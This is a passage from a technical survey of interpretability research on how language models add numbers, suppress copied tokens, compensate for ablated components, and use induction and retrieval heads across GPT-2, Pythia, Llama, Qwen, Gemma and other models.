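The features form two routes. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and on it a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

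The last-digit feature works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise. But the model doesn't follow the school method of adding digits from right to left. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got the answer, it described that method anyway, including carrying the 1.

This account has two limitations that the others don't. The routes primarily describe the transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs they replace. The model's weights are also not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it.

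### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

All the accounts of pretrained models separate the rough size of the answer from its last digit. For 36 + 59, GPT-J's circle with period 10 and Claude's last-digit feature both indicate a last digit of 5, as would a Llama neuron that responds to sums with a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. The slow waves in GPT-2 XL and the neurons that respond to ranges of results indicate the rough size. The mod-10 features of successor heads and the greater-than circuit's range of later years show a similar contrast.

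Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Transcoders describe activations with separate features, so they would tend to break a circle of last digits into ten pieces. Fitting waves or sorting neurons by rule also tends to turn up the pattern being tested for. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J, where the same neuron could easily count as a wave in one study and a rule in the other.

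A model with many narrow neurons can also still be using an algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' toy model, most neurons each follow sines and cosines of a single frequency. Viewed alone, such a neuron would look like a rule that applies to certain remainders, but together the neurons compute the trigonometric identities. Switching off some of them would do the most damage to the model's answers to the sums on which those neurons are most active, as in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments.

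The helix for the sum doesn't prove that the model uses the Clock, either. The Pizza also produces a vector that points to the angle of $a+b$, and a lookup table whose ten outputs lie on a circle could do the same. The Pizza's vector gets shorter when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, so researchers could distinguish it from the Clock by checking whether the length depends on $a-b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report this test.

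Llama-3.1-8B may really add differently from GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The helix described individual numbers well in Llama, but it described the sum less well than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama-3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

They suggest that Llama's gated MLPs explain the weaker fit. A gated MLP multiplies two signals together, which the simpler MLPs in the other two models can't do directly. But the Clock needs multiplication, so gating could equally have made the Clock easier to learn. Llama is also much more accurate, and it was trained on different data. Any of these differences could be the cause.

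### The same components outside plain sums

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on cyclic concepts such as months and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model seems to add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, using Fourier features suited to base ten, and then convert 14 into February, although a model could find the answer in one step on a circle of twelve. This suggests that Llama's addition components aren't just rules tied to prompts like "36+59=". The study isolated 28 neurons that write to these features. It didn't analyse how the model makes the final conversion or claim that other models do the same.

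Llama uses base-ten addition even where a shorter method exists, which is better evidence for a general addition mechanism than the helix fits alone do provide. It doesn't show whether the 28 neurons apply the trigonometric identities or separate rules.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied an expanded version of Nikankin and colleagues' classification to arithmetic written in symbols, in words and as code. In the models it tested, neurons usually kept some of the same rules in all three forms, but their full sets of rules matched less often.

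In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in ordinary documents. One was a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

Even small models can reuse addition in this way. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained one to add modulo a fixed number, with the numbers given either directly or through variables. The same part of the model handled both cases, and on its own it added pairs of numbers with 99.94% accuracy. The inputs to its neurons were almost exactly sums of two waves, one for each number. The paper takes this as confirmation of the established periodic mechanism. But this part adds the two numbers' vectors before a single MLP processes them, as the Pizza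 does, so it isn't necessarily the Clock.

### Other families and other tokenizers

Periodic number vectors appear in many model families. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found them similar enough across families to be largely interchangeable between models. Making the vectors more regular could also reduce arithmetic errors, which suggests that the models use them.

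At least one model departs from the usual pattern. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B does so, and therefore questions how far Zhou and colleagues' conclusions extend. The model must still represent numbers somehow, so it would be a good place to look for a different way of adding.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests that the shared pattern may be superficial. All the language models it examined had periodic components in their number vectors, but whether a simple linear rule could also separate classes of numbers depended on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser. Two models could therefore have the same periods while only one arranges the numbers in a way that later layers can easily read.

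The tokenizer mattered even more in models trained only to add. When numbers were split into several three-digit tokens, the model had to compute each token of the answer modulo 1000, and it developed circles. When each number was a single token, several methods worked, and which one the model learned depended on the optimiser. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues, whose numbers were all single tokens, found no waves in the model they trained from scratch.

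Other researchers describe pretrained models as having separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, even some models that read a three-digit number as one token have these circuits. Separate circuits for each digit would fit the circles with periods 10 and 100 better than they would fit the neurons that respond to a range such as 150 to 180.

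Models that split numbers into digits must add differently in at least one respect. To add 36 and 59, Gemma-2-9B splits 36 into "3" and "6" and has to output the 9 of 95 before the 5, so it has to compute whether 6 + 9 carries before it outputs anything. A model that outputs 95 as one token can instead combine a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit in the final scores. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Nikankin and colleagues studied a model that splits numbers into digits, and both groups warn that their conclusions might not apply to one.

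## Copy suppression and negative heads

Two heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues could only guess why training would produce heads that make the model worse at a task, and suggested that they hedge against large losses. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it follows a simple rule that usually helps the model there. Negative heads also occur in GPT-2 medium and Pythia, but some of those help with IOI.

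### What head 10.7 does

Given the text "All's fair in love and", components in the earlier layers raise the score of "love", since a word that has appeared once is more likely than usual to appear again. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that score, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In another of their examples, the head lowers the score of "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word is "passwords".

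The head can attend to the right word because the residual stream at "and" already contains a partial prediction of "love". The head's query encodes this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love".

Both halves of this rule are visible in the weights. The test for the output half uses the same table as the test for successor heads, $W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, which gives the effect of attending to each token on the score of every token. For a copy suppression head, the entry for the effect of attending to "love" on the score of "love" should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own score is among the ten that fall most when head 10.7 attends to it.

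For the attention half, McDougall and colleagues compared every possible prediction with every possible earlier token:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match for a prediction of that token was the token itself.

The match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the current token instead of the predicted one. This suggests that the head doesn't simply attend to earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate-token heads do. The test was needed because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens.

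### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, the researchers removed everything else. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and compared this with the shift from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

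$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}.$$

The result was 76.9%, averaged over text like GPT-2's training data. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

Restricting the head to strongly predicted tokens, without the other restriction, preserved 95.2% of its effect, so nearly all of the head's effect comes from tokens that the model is already predicting. This alone doesn't show that the head attends to those tokens because they are predicted. A stricter version, which rebuilt the queries from the predictions, explained less, so the queries probably also contain something else. McDougall and colleagues also can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

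Even with these gaps, this result is much broader than those for most circuits, because it covers ordinary text rather than one kind of sentence.

It is less clear why such heads form. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hedging theory. But the heads may form to correct naive copying by earlier components, with better calibration as a side effect.

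*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives some support to the second theory. It studied three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each, the preference for the correct name over a repeated one fell below chance for part of training. At the low point, the models were already raising the repeated name's score. They developed suppression of that name later, as the preference for the correct name recovered.

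### Checks in GPT-2 medium and Pythia

McDougall and colleagues ran the attention half of the weight test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that hurt IOI performance the most. This is good evidence that GPT-2 medium has the same type of component. It also suggests that the model has negative heads, which Merullo and colleagues' account of the circuit leaves out.

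The evidence for Pythia is weaker. The researchers compared each head's behaviour on IOI with its behaviour on repeated random tokens. On the repeated tokens, a negative head lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would predict. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both tests. Some Pythia heads also showed both behaviours, but less strongly.

The Pythia result still helps to rule out dropout and GPT-2's shared vectors as requirements for copy suppression, because Pythia was trained without dropout and uses separate vectors for reading and scoring tokens. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a detailed account of the mechanism in either of the other models.

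### Negative heads that hurt and negative heads that help

On the John and Mary sentence, the effect of a negative head depends on which name it attends to:

| Model | Negative heads | Name they mainly attend to | Effect on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10.7, 11.10 | Mary | Hurt |
| GPT-2 medium | 19.1 | The second John | Helps |
| Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Vary with model and checkpoint | John | Help |

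Merullo and colleagues found that negative head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed more to the logit difference than any other head in their path patching, including the movers that copy "Mary". Negative heads reduce the logit difference in GPT-2 small, so a researcher who expected the same in GPT-2 medium would wrongly predict that the circuit's most important head lowers it.

Tigges and colleagues explain the Pythia result by pointing out that both names already have high scores when the copy suppression heads act, and that the heads respond by lowering the one that occurs more often. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a head's attention to a position depends only on how strongly the model is predicting the word there, and let $s_M$ and $s_J$ be the head's attention scores for "Mary" and "John" before the softmax. "John" occurs at two positions, so the head's total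 attention to each name is proportional to

$$a_M \propto e^{s_M}, \qquad a_J \propto 2e^{s_J}.$$

If each unit of attention lowers a name's logit by $c$, the head changes the logit difference by

$$-c\,a_M + c\,a_J = c\,(a_J - a_M).$$

When the two scores are equal, "John" gets twice as much attention and the head helps. The head hurts only when $s_M$ exceeds $s_J$ by more than $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). In GPT-2 small, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already raised "Mary" before head 10.7 acts, which would push the gap past this threshold. The same rule can therefore help in one model and hurt in another, depending on how far ahead the correct name is when the head acts.

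This account fits GPT-2 small well, but it doesn't easily explain head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium. Most of GPT-2 medium's movers are in layers 14 to 18, so "Mary" should be well ahead by layer 19, and under this account the head would attend to "Mary". A head that matched only words would also attend about equally to both "John"s, but 19.1 attends to the second one.

Merullo and colleagues looked for the heads that influence 19.1's queries and found mainly 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. Few of these heads also direct the movers. They suggest that a larger model may be able to control its movers and its negative head separately, but they haven't tested this. Head 19.1 is a negative head because it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. It probably isn't a copy suppression head in McDougall and colleagues' sense, because the heads that stood out in their test of GPT-2 medium were ones that hurt.

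Pythia's copy suppression heads are also partly independent of the rest of the circuit because, unlike its name movers, they don't use the output of the S-inhibition heads. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a copy suppression head if copy suppression explained more than 10% of its effect, so some of these heads may mostly do other things. For head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, copy suppression explained 76.9%.

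The heads in *Copying Before Suppression* also attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name. They are head 8.9 in the 160M model (93% average attention), 12.12 in the 410M model (34%) and 11.0 in the 1B model (53%). The study chose them because removing them most weakened the preference for the correct name. But an S-inhibition head would also attend to the second occurrence, and removing it would also weaken that preference, so these two facts can't show that the heads lower the repeated name's score directly.

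The three models in the table therefore have the same type of head, at least in terms of what it writes, but its causal role on this task is reversed. The signals that control these heads also seem to come from different places, so the algorithm differs at this step even though the main path through the movers is similar.

### How later heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers, other heads made up for most of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Copy suppression explains part of it, because a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" in response to the name movers has less to suppress once they are gone.

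McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution before and after the removal, and divided its increase by the total increase. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Backup name movers copy names rather than suppress them. They attend less to "Mary" while the main name movers are predicting it, so their attention to it rises when the main name movers are removed. They also seem to respond to something other than the prediction, because deleting only the "Mary" direction from the main name movers' output had little effect on most of them.

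Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 small and the IOI task. McGrath and colleagues found it in Chinchilla 7B, a smaller version of Chinchilla 70B, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found two further causes. One is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when a component's output is removed. The other is small sets of MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output and stop when that output is removed.

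They illustrate the cancelling with a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The first component's direct effect is $x$, but removing it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$.

This makes ablation results hard to compare between models. Suppose the name movers in one model add 3 to the logit difference and later heads cancel 70% of that, while those in a second model add 0.9 and nothing cancels it. Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.9 in both models, although they add more than three times as much in the first. Name movers that add equal amounts can also look essential in one model and almost useless in the other. A table of accuracy drops, such as Xu's for Pythia and OLMo, can't distinguish these cases.

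Negative heads also cause a problem for methods that select only components that help. Such a method would include head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium's circuit but omit head 10.7 from GPT-2 small's, so the two circuits would seem to differ in whether they have a negative head.

### Is it really repair?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 preprint, argues that the components that seem to compensate for ablation already oppose the signal in the intact model. In its account, ablation removes the signal they were opposing, and they aren't reacting to damage.

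Ordinary ablation can't settle this, since it compares only two states, with the component and without it. The researchers instead varied the strength of the signal gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and the model had to say which kind each was. If the main component has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

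$$\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a'.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model is intact, at 0 the component gives no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it signals the opposite answer. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. A component that was always opposing the signal would change gradually, and the paper proposes a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

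where $E$ is the later component's contribution to the right answer. A negative $\gamma$ makes it what the paper calls a counterweight.

For example, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B contributes, on its fitted line, about −0.94 to the right answer in the intact model, −0.22 at the midpoint, and +0.51 when the signal is fully reversed. Someone who compared only the intact model with the midpoint would conclude that the neuron had repaired 0.72 of the damage.

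The study covered instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. Of the 81 later components tested across the four models, 68 responded reliably to changes in those neurons, and 52 of them were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

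Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two other strengths fairly well, but those two lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted them better. The results therefore support a gradual response more than an exactly linear one, but a gradual response is enough for the main argument.

The test on GPT-2 small is more relevant here because other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. It varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Two backup heads hardly responded.

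The exception was the other negative head, 11.10, whose response first fell and then rose. Head 11.10 depends on the name movers largely through head 10.7. When 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, more of the prediction is left for 11.10 to suppress, which partly hides 11.10's response to the name movers. When the researchers varied 10.7 together with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope nearly quadrupled.

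The two papers agree about head 10.7. It suppresses "Mary" in the intact model, so calling the change a repair is misleading. The argument is less convincing for the backup heads. A head also has a negative slope if it contributes nothing while the name movers work and 0.1 when their signal is neutral. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads did not have large negative effects in the intact model and began to help after the ablation. These heads may well respond gradually, but most people would still call them backups.

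*Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results don't rule out components that switch on only under ablation. The sample is also small, at ten heads on one task, and which heads pass depends somewhat on the fitting choices. When the fit leaves out the data from the intact model, two heads that the name movers can influence no longer pass, and one that they can't influence does.

Under either interpretation, removing the name movers still understates what they write, so ablation is not a fair measure of importance. The preprint also notes that replacing a head's output with its average weakens the signal by different amounts on different prompts. For head 9.6, the average fell outside the range between the two prompts' own values on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The same ablation can therefore affect two heads, or two models, quite differently.

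### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The counterweights in Llama, Qwen and Gemma show that GPT-2 is not the only model with components that oppose its answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also cites an analysis of 18 models in which contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those for it. But the counterweights are mostly neurons and other small units that affect a true-or-false answer, and the experiment does not test whether they suppress a word because it appeared earlier in the text.

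Gemma 3 provides a closer parallel. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looked for heads that help the model abandon its original answer when a prompt is negated. In the 12B model, restoring five heads to their outputs without the negation moved the preference between the original and new answers 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random sets of five. In the 4B model, restoring a separately chosen set of five moved it 29.5% of the way back, compared with 12.0% for random heads.

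One of the five heads in the 12B model, 31.13, works partly through the answer words in the prompt. Restoring only what it takes from those words made the original answer about 14% more probable and the alternative slightly less probable. This resembles the behavior of a negative head, but it isn't yet evidence of copy suppression, since the experiment doesn't show that the head attends to those words because the model is predicting them. The paper doesn't assume that all the heads it selected do the same job.

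The weight test could help settle this for all three families, since it needs no prompts. The output half would work much as it does in GPT-2. In models with rotary positions, the match between a query and a key also depends on the distance between the two words, so researchers would have to repeat the attention half at several distances. If a head passed both halves, they could check which name it suppresses on IOI and whether that helps or hurts.

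## Induction heads and long-context retrieval heads

When a token recurs, an induction head raises the score of whatever followed it the first time, which is the opposite of a copy suppression head's effect. Researchers have found induction heads in more models than any other component, from two-layer toy models to Llama and Qwen, but it is less clear how much large models rely on them. Retrieval heads copy information from a distant place in a long prompt. Removing them clearly damages large models, but different tests identify different heads.

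### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues explained the induction mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether it also explains in-context learning in larger models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on, and measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

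"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, but one series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens.

In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the gap in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

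The researchers also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the coincidence in timing doesn't prove it. They changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than without the change. They also ablated heads one at a time in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

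They had no ablations for the series that went up to 13 billion parameters. Their own summary of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

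They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the timing is less precise for those models. They acknowledge that a more general ability, such as combining heads in different layers, could appear in the same window and produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that also help.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence for somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences and made the largest much worse at it. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The models may need induction heads less on ordinary text, because in these synthetic sequences the earlier tokens are the only clue to what comes next.

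Some heads that pass the random-token test also match patterns that aren't exact repeats. In the 13B model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helps with translation. As the model writes a sentence in French, the head attends to the English word to be translated next. Another head works on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories.

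The test also doesn't distinguish between the two ways of building an induction head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses the one that rotary models can't, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Induction heads in GPT-2 and Llama are therefore the same type of component but may use different algorithms.

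In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also noticed a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the score of the token they attend to. They did not explain these heads. McDougall and colleagues later used the same behaviour on repeated tokens as one sign of a negative head.

### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning more often means inferring a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should answer "dry". An induction head can't produce this answer by copying, because "dry" isn't in the prompt.

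Other researchers had found heads whose output represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding up the average outputs of these heads gives a function vector, which can make the model do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B.

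To score a head $a$, they first averaged its output over correct prompts for a task, which gives $\bar a$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold, wet:") and inserted the average output into the head. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

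The top 2% of heads by function-vector score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score. In seven models the two sets shared no heads, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

The researchers replaced 1% to 20% of heads with their average output and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones.

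Some of that damage came from heads that scored highly on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the 70M model, removing either type had similar effects.

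The trend with size is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. The top 2% of heads that were protected is about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9B but only one in Pythia-70M, so the control is much weaker in small models. The models also all come from the GPT-2 and Pythia families except Llama-2-7B, which had unusually low function-vector scores.

The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. The researchers chose these heads by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, which is close to what the ablation measures, but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

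These results are compatible with those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference between the two effects shrank as models grew. Induction heads seem to help with general prediction late in a text, even in models that hardly need them to learn a task from examples.

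In Pythia, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens and function-vector heads after about 34 billion. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. This would also explain why accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did.

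Yin and Steinhardt say their results challenge strong versions of the universality hypothesis. Both types of head exist across most of these models, so the results mainly challenge the claim that the heads keep the same causal role as models grow.

### Finding a needle in a long document

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document and asks a question about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to find the heads that copy the answer. One of their needles begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

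As the model writes its answer, the researchers check which token each head attends to most. A head gets credit for a token if that token is in the needle and is the one the model is writing. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

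In each model studied from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token.

Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score to below 50, while masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. Without its retrieval heads, one Llama-2 model still wrote fluent sentences but could no longer find the answer, and recommended going to the beach instead. In Mistral, masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning and answers to questions about news articles, but made little difference when the model answered directly from memory.

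Wu and colleagues also compared the scores of all heads between pairs of models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and versions of it with further training, which is good evidence that further training mostly keeps the same retrieval heads. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, but this is very little evidence that their retrieval heads differ, because head numbers are arbitrary. Two families could have equivalent retrieval heads at similar depths and still show almost no correlation.

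### Long-range induction or a separate type?

Wu and colleagues say that induction heads look for repeated patterns, while retrieval heads redirect information according to the context. Their score doesn't separate the two. Suppose the model has just written "sandwich". An induction head would attend to "in", the token after "sandwich" in the needle, the model would write "in", and the head would get credit as a retrieval head.

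Induction alone might not find the first word of the answer, because the model has to get from the question to the needle. But the question usually repeats the words just before the answer in the needle. A model that begins its reply with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" could use induction to find the first word of the answer too.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), a single-author preprint, also treats the two types as related but distinct. The needle is a sentence that begins "The secret passphrase is" and ends with a random code. A head counts as a retrieval head if it attends most to the needle at the position where the answer begins. This test is less likely to pick up heads that only continue a copy that has already started. Neither study reports how many of its retrieval heads pass the repeated-token test, although this would be easy to check.

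*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In a 7B model reading ordinary prose, induction based on a single matching token accounted for less than 2% of attention, but nearly all the heads that responded strongly to a one-token match attended more when a longer passage matched. This would matter in a long document, where "in" may occur thousands of times but "a sandwich in" only once.

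The same paper tested models on items planted in documents, using questions that shared no content words with the items. Models answered correctly at least 90% of the time when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. Retrieval over very long distances therefore seems to depend on matching words, as induction does. But a head could match words in the question without using the induction mechanism, so induction heads and retrieval heads probably overlap without being identical.

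### Scoring heads by what they write

Another weakness of the retrieval score is that it ignores what a head writes. On the John and Mary sentence, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small mainly attends to "Mary", and the model usually answers "Mary". Such a score would count this as retrieval even though the head lowers the logit for "Mary".

The score also misses heads that attend to one word and raise the score of another. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measure how much a head adds to the right answer from each position. For position $j$, this is

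$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\left(\alpha_j\, W_O v_j\right),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to that position, $v_j$ is the value vector there, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the right answer. It is direct logit attribution, split up by where the information came from.

They then compare the needle with the rest of the document. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the score is

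$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j,$$

averaged over the answer tokens the model gets right. The fraction scales the second sum down to a stretch as long as the needle.

Gema and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B in which the needle mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki, and the right answer is "Yuki". Head 16.1 gives a "Kiasma" token only 8% of its attention. Through this head, however, the needle's 12 tokens together add 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki", compared with 0.23 for a stretch of the same length elsewhere.

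Gema and colleagues describe the head as transforming "Kiasma" into the answer. But nothing about a museum suggests the name "Yuki", so the name must be somewhere in the document. Earlier heads could have added it to the residual stream at "Kiasma", and head 16.1 could be copying it from there, which would produce the same score.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, two Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions can't be answered by matching words with the needle. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average one, so its attention no longer depended on the question. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's answers matched the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they ablated 50 heads.

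| How they chose the 50 heads | Score |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Literal copying on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Literal copying on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |

Random ablations left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest logit contribution also brought the score close to zero in four of the other models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

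The method selects heads that contribute to the right answer, so we might expect this result whatever the heads do. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated heads that contribute about as much to the right answer, but mostly from outside the needle. This did no more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating the top heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts close to normal, so these heads aren't just important in general.

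Measuring what a head writes may not always be better than measuring where it attends. In Qwen3-8B, about half the improvement over literal copying came from the attention-based method, which ignores what heads write. The two methods performed about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by logit contribution.

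The new heads do not replace the old ones either. Ablating the new heads also damaged literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less severely. On questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, the literal-copy heads mattered more in Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1.

Like other forms of direct logit attribution, the score misses heads that only influence where later heads attend. Activation patching, which also measures indirect effects, ranked the heads differently. The two methods' top ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore describe their heads as important as a group and don't claim that each one is essential.

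### When the test defines the type

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads universal because they found them in every long-context model they studied. A transformer can move information between positions only through attention, so if it can repeat a sentence from many pages earlier, some of its heads must have read that sentence or passed it along. With a threshold as low as 0.1, it would be surprising if no head qualified as a retrieval head.

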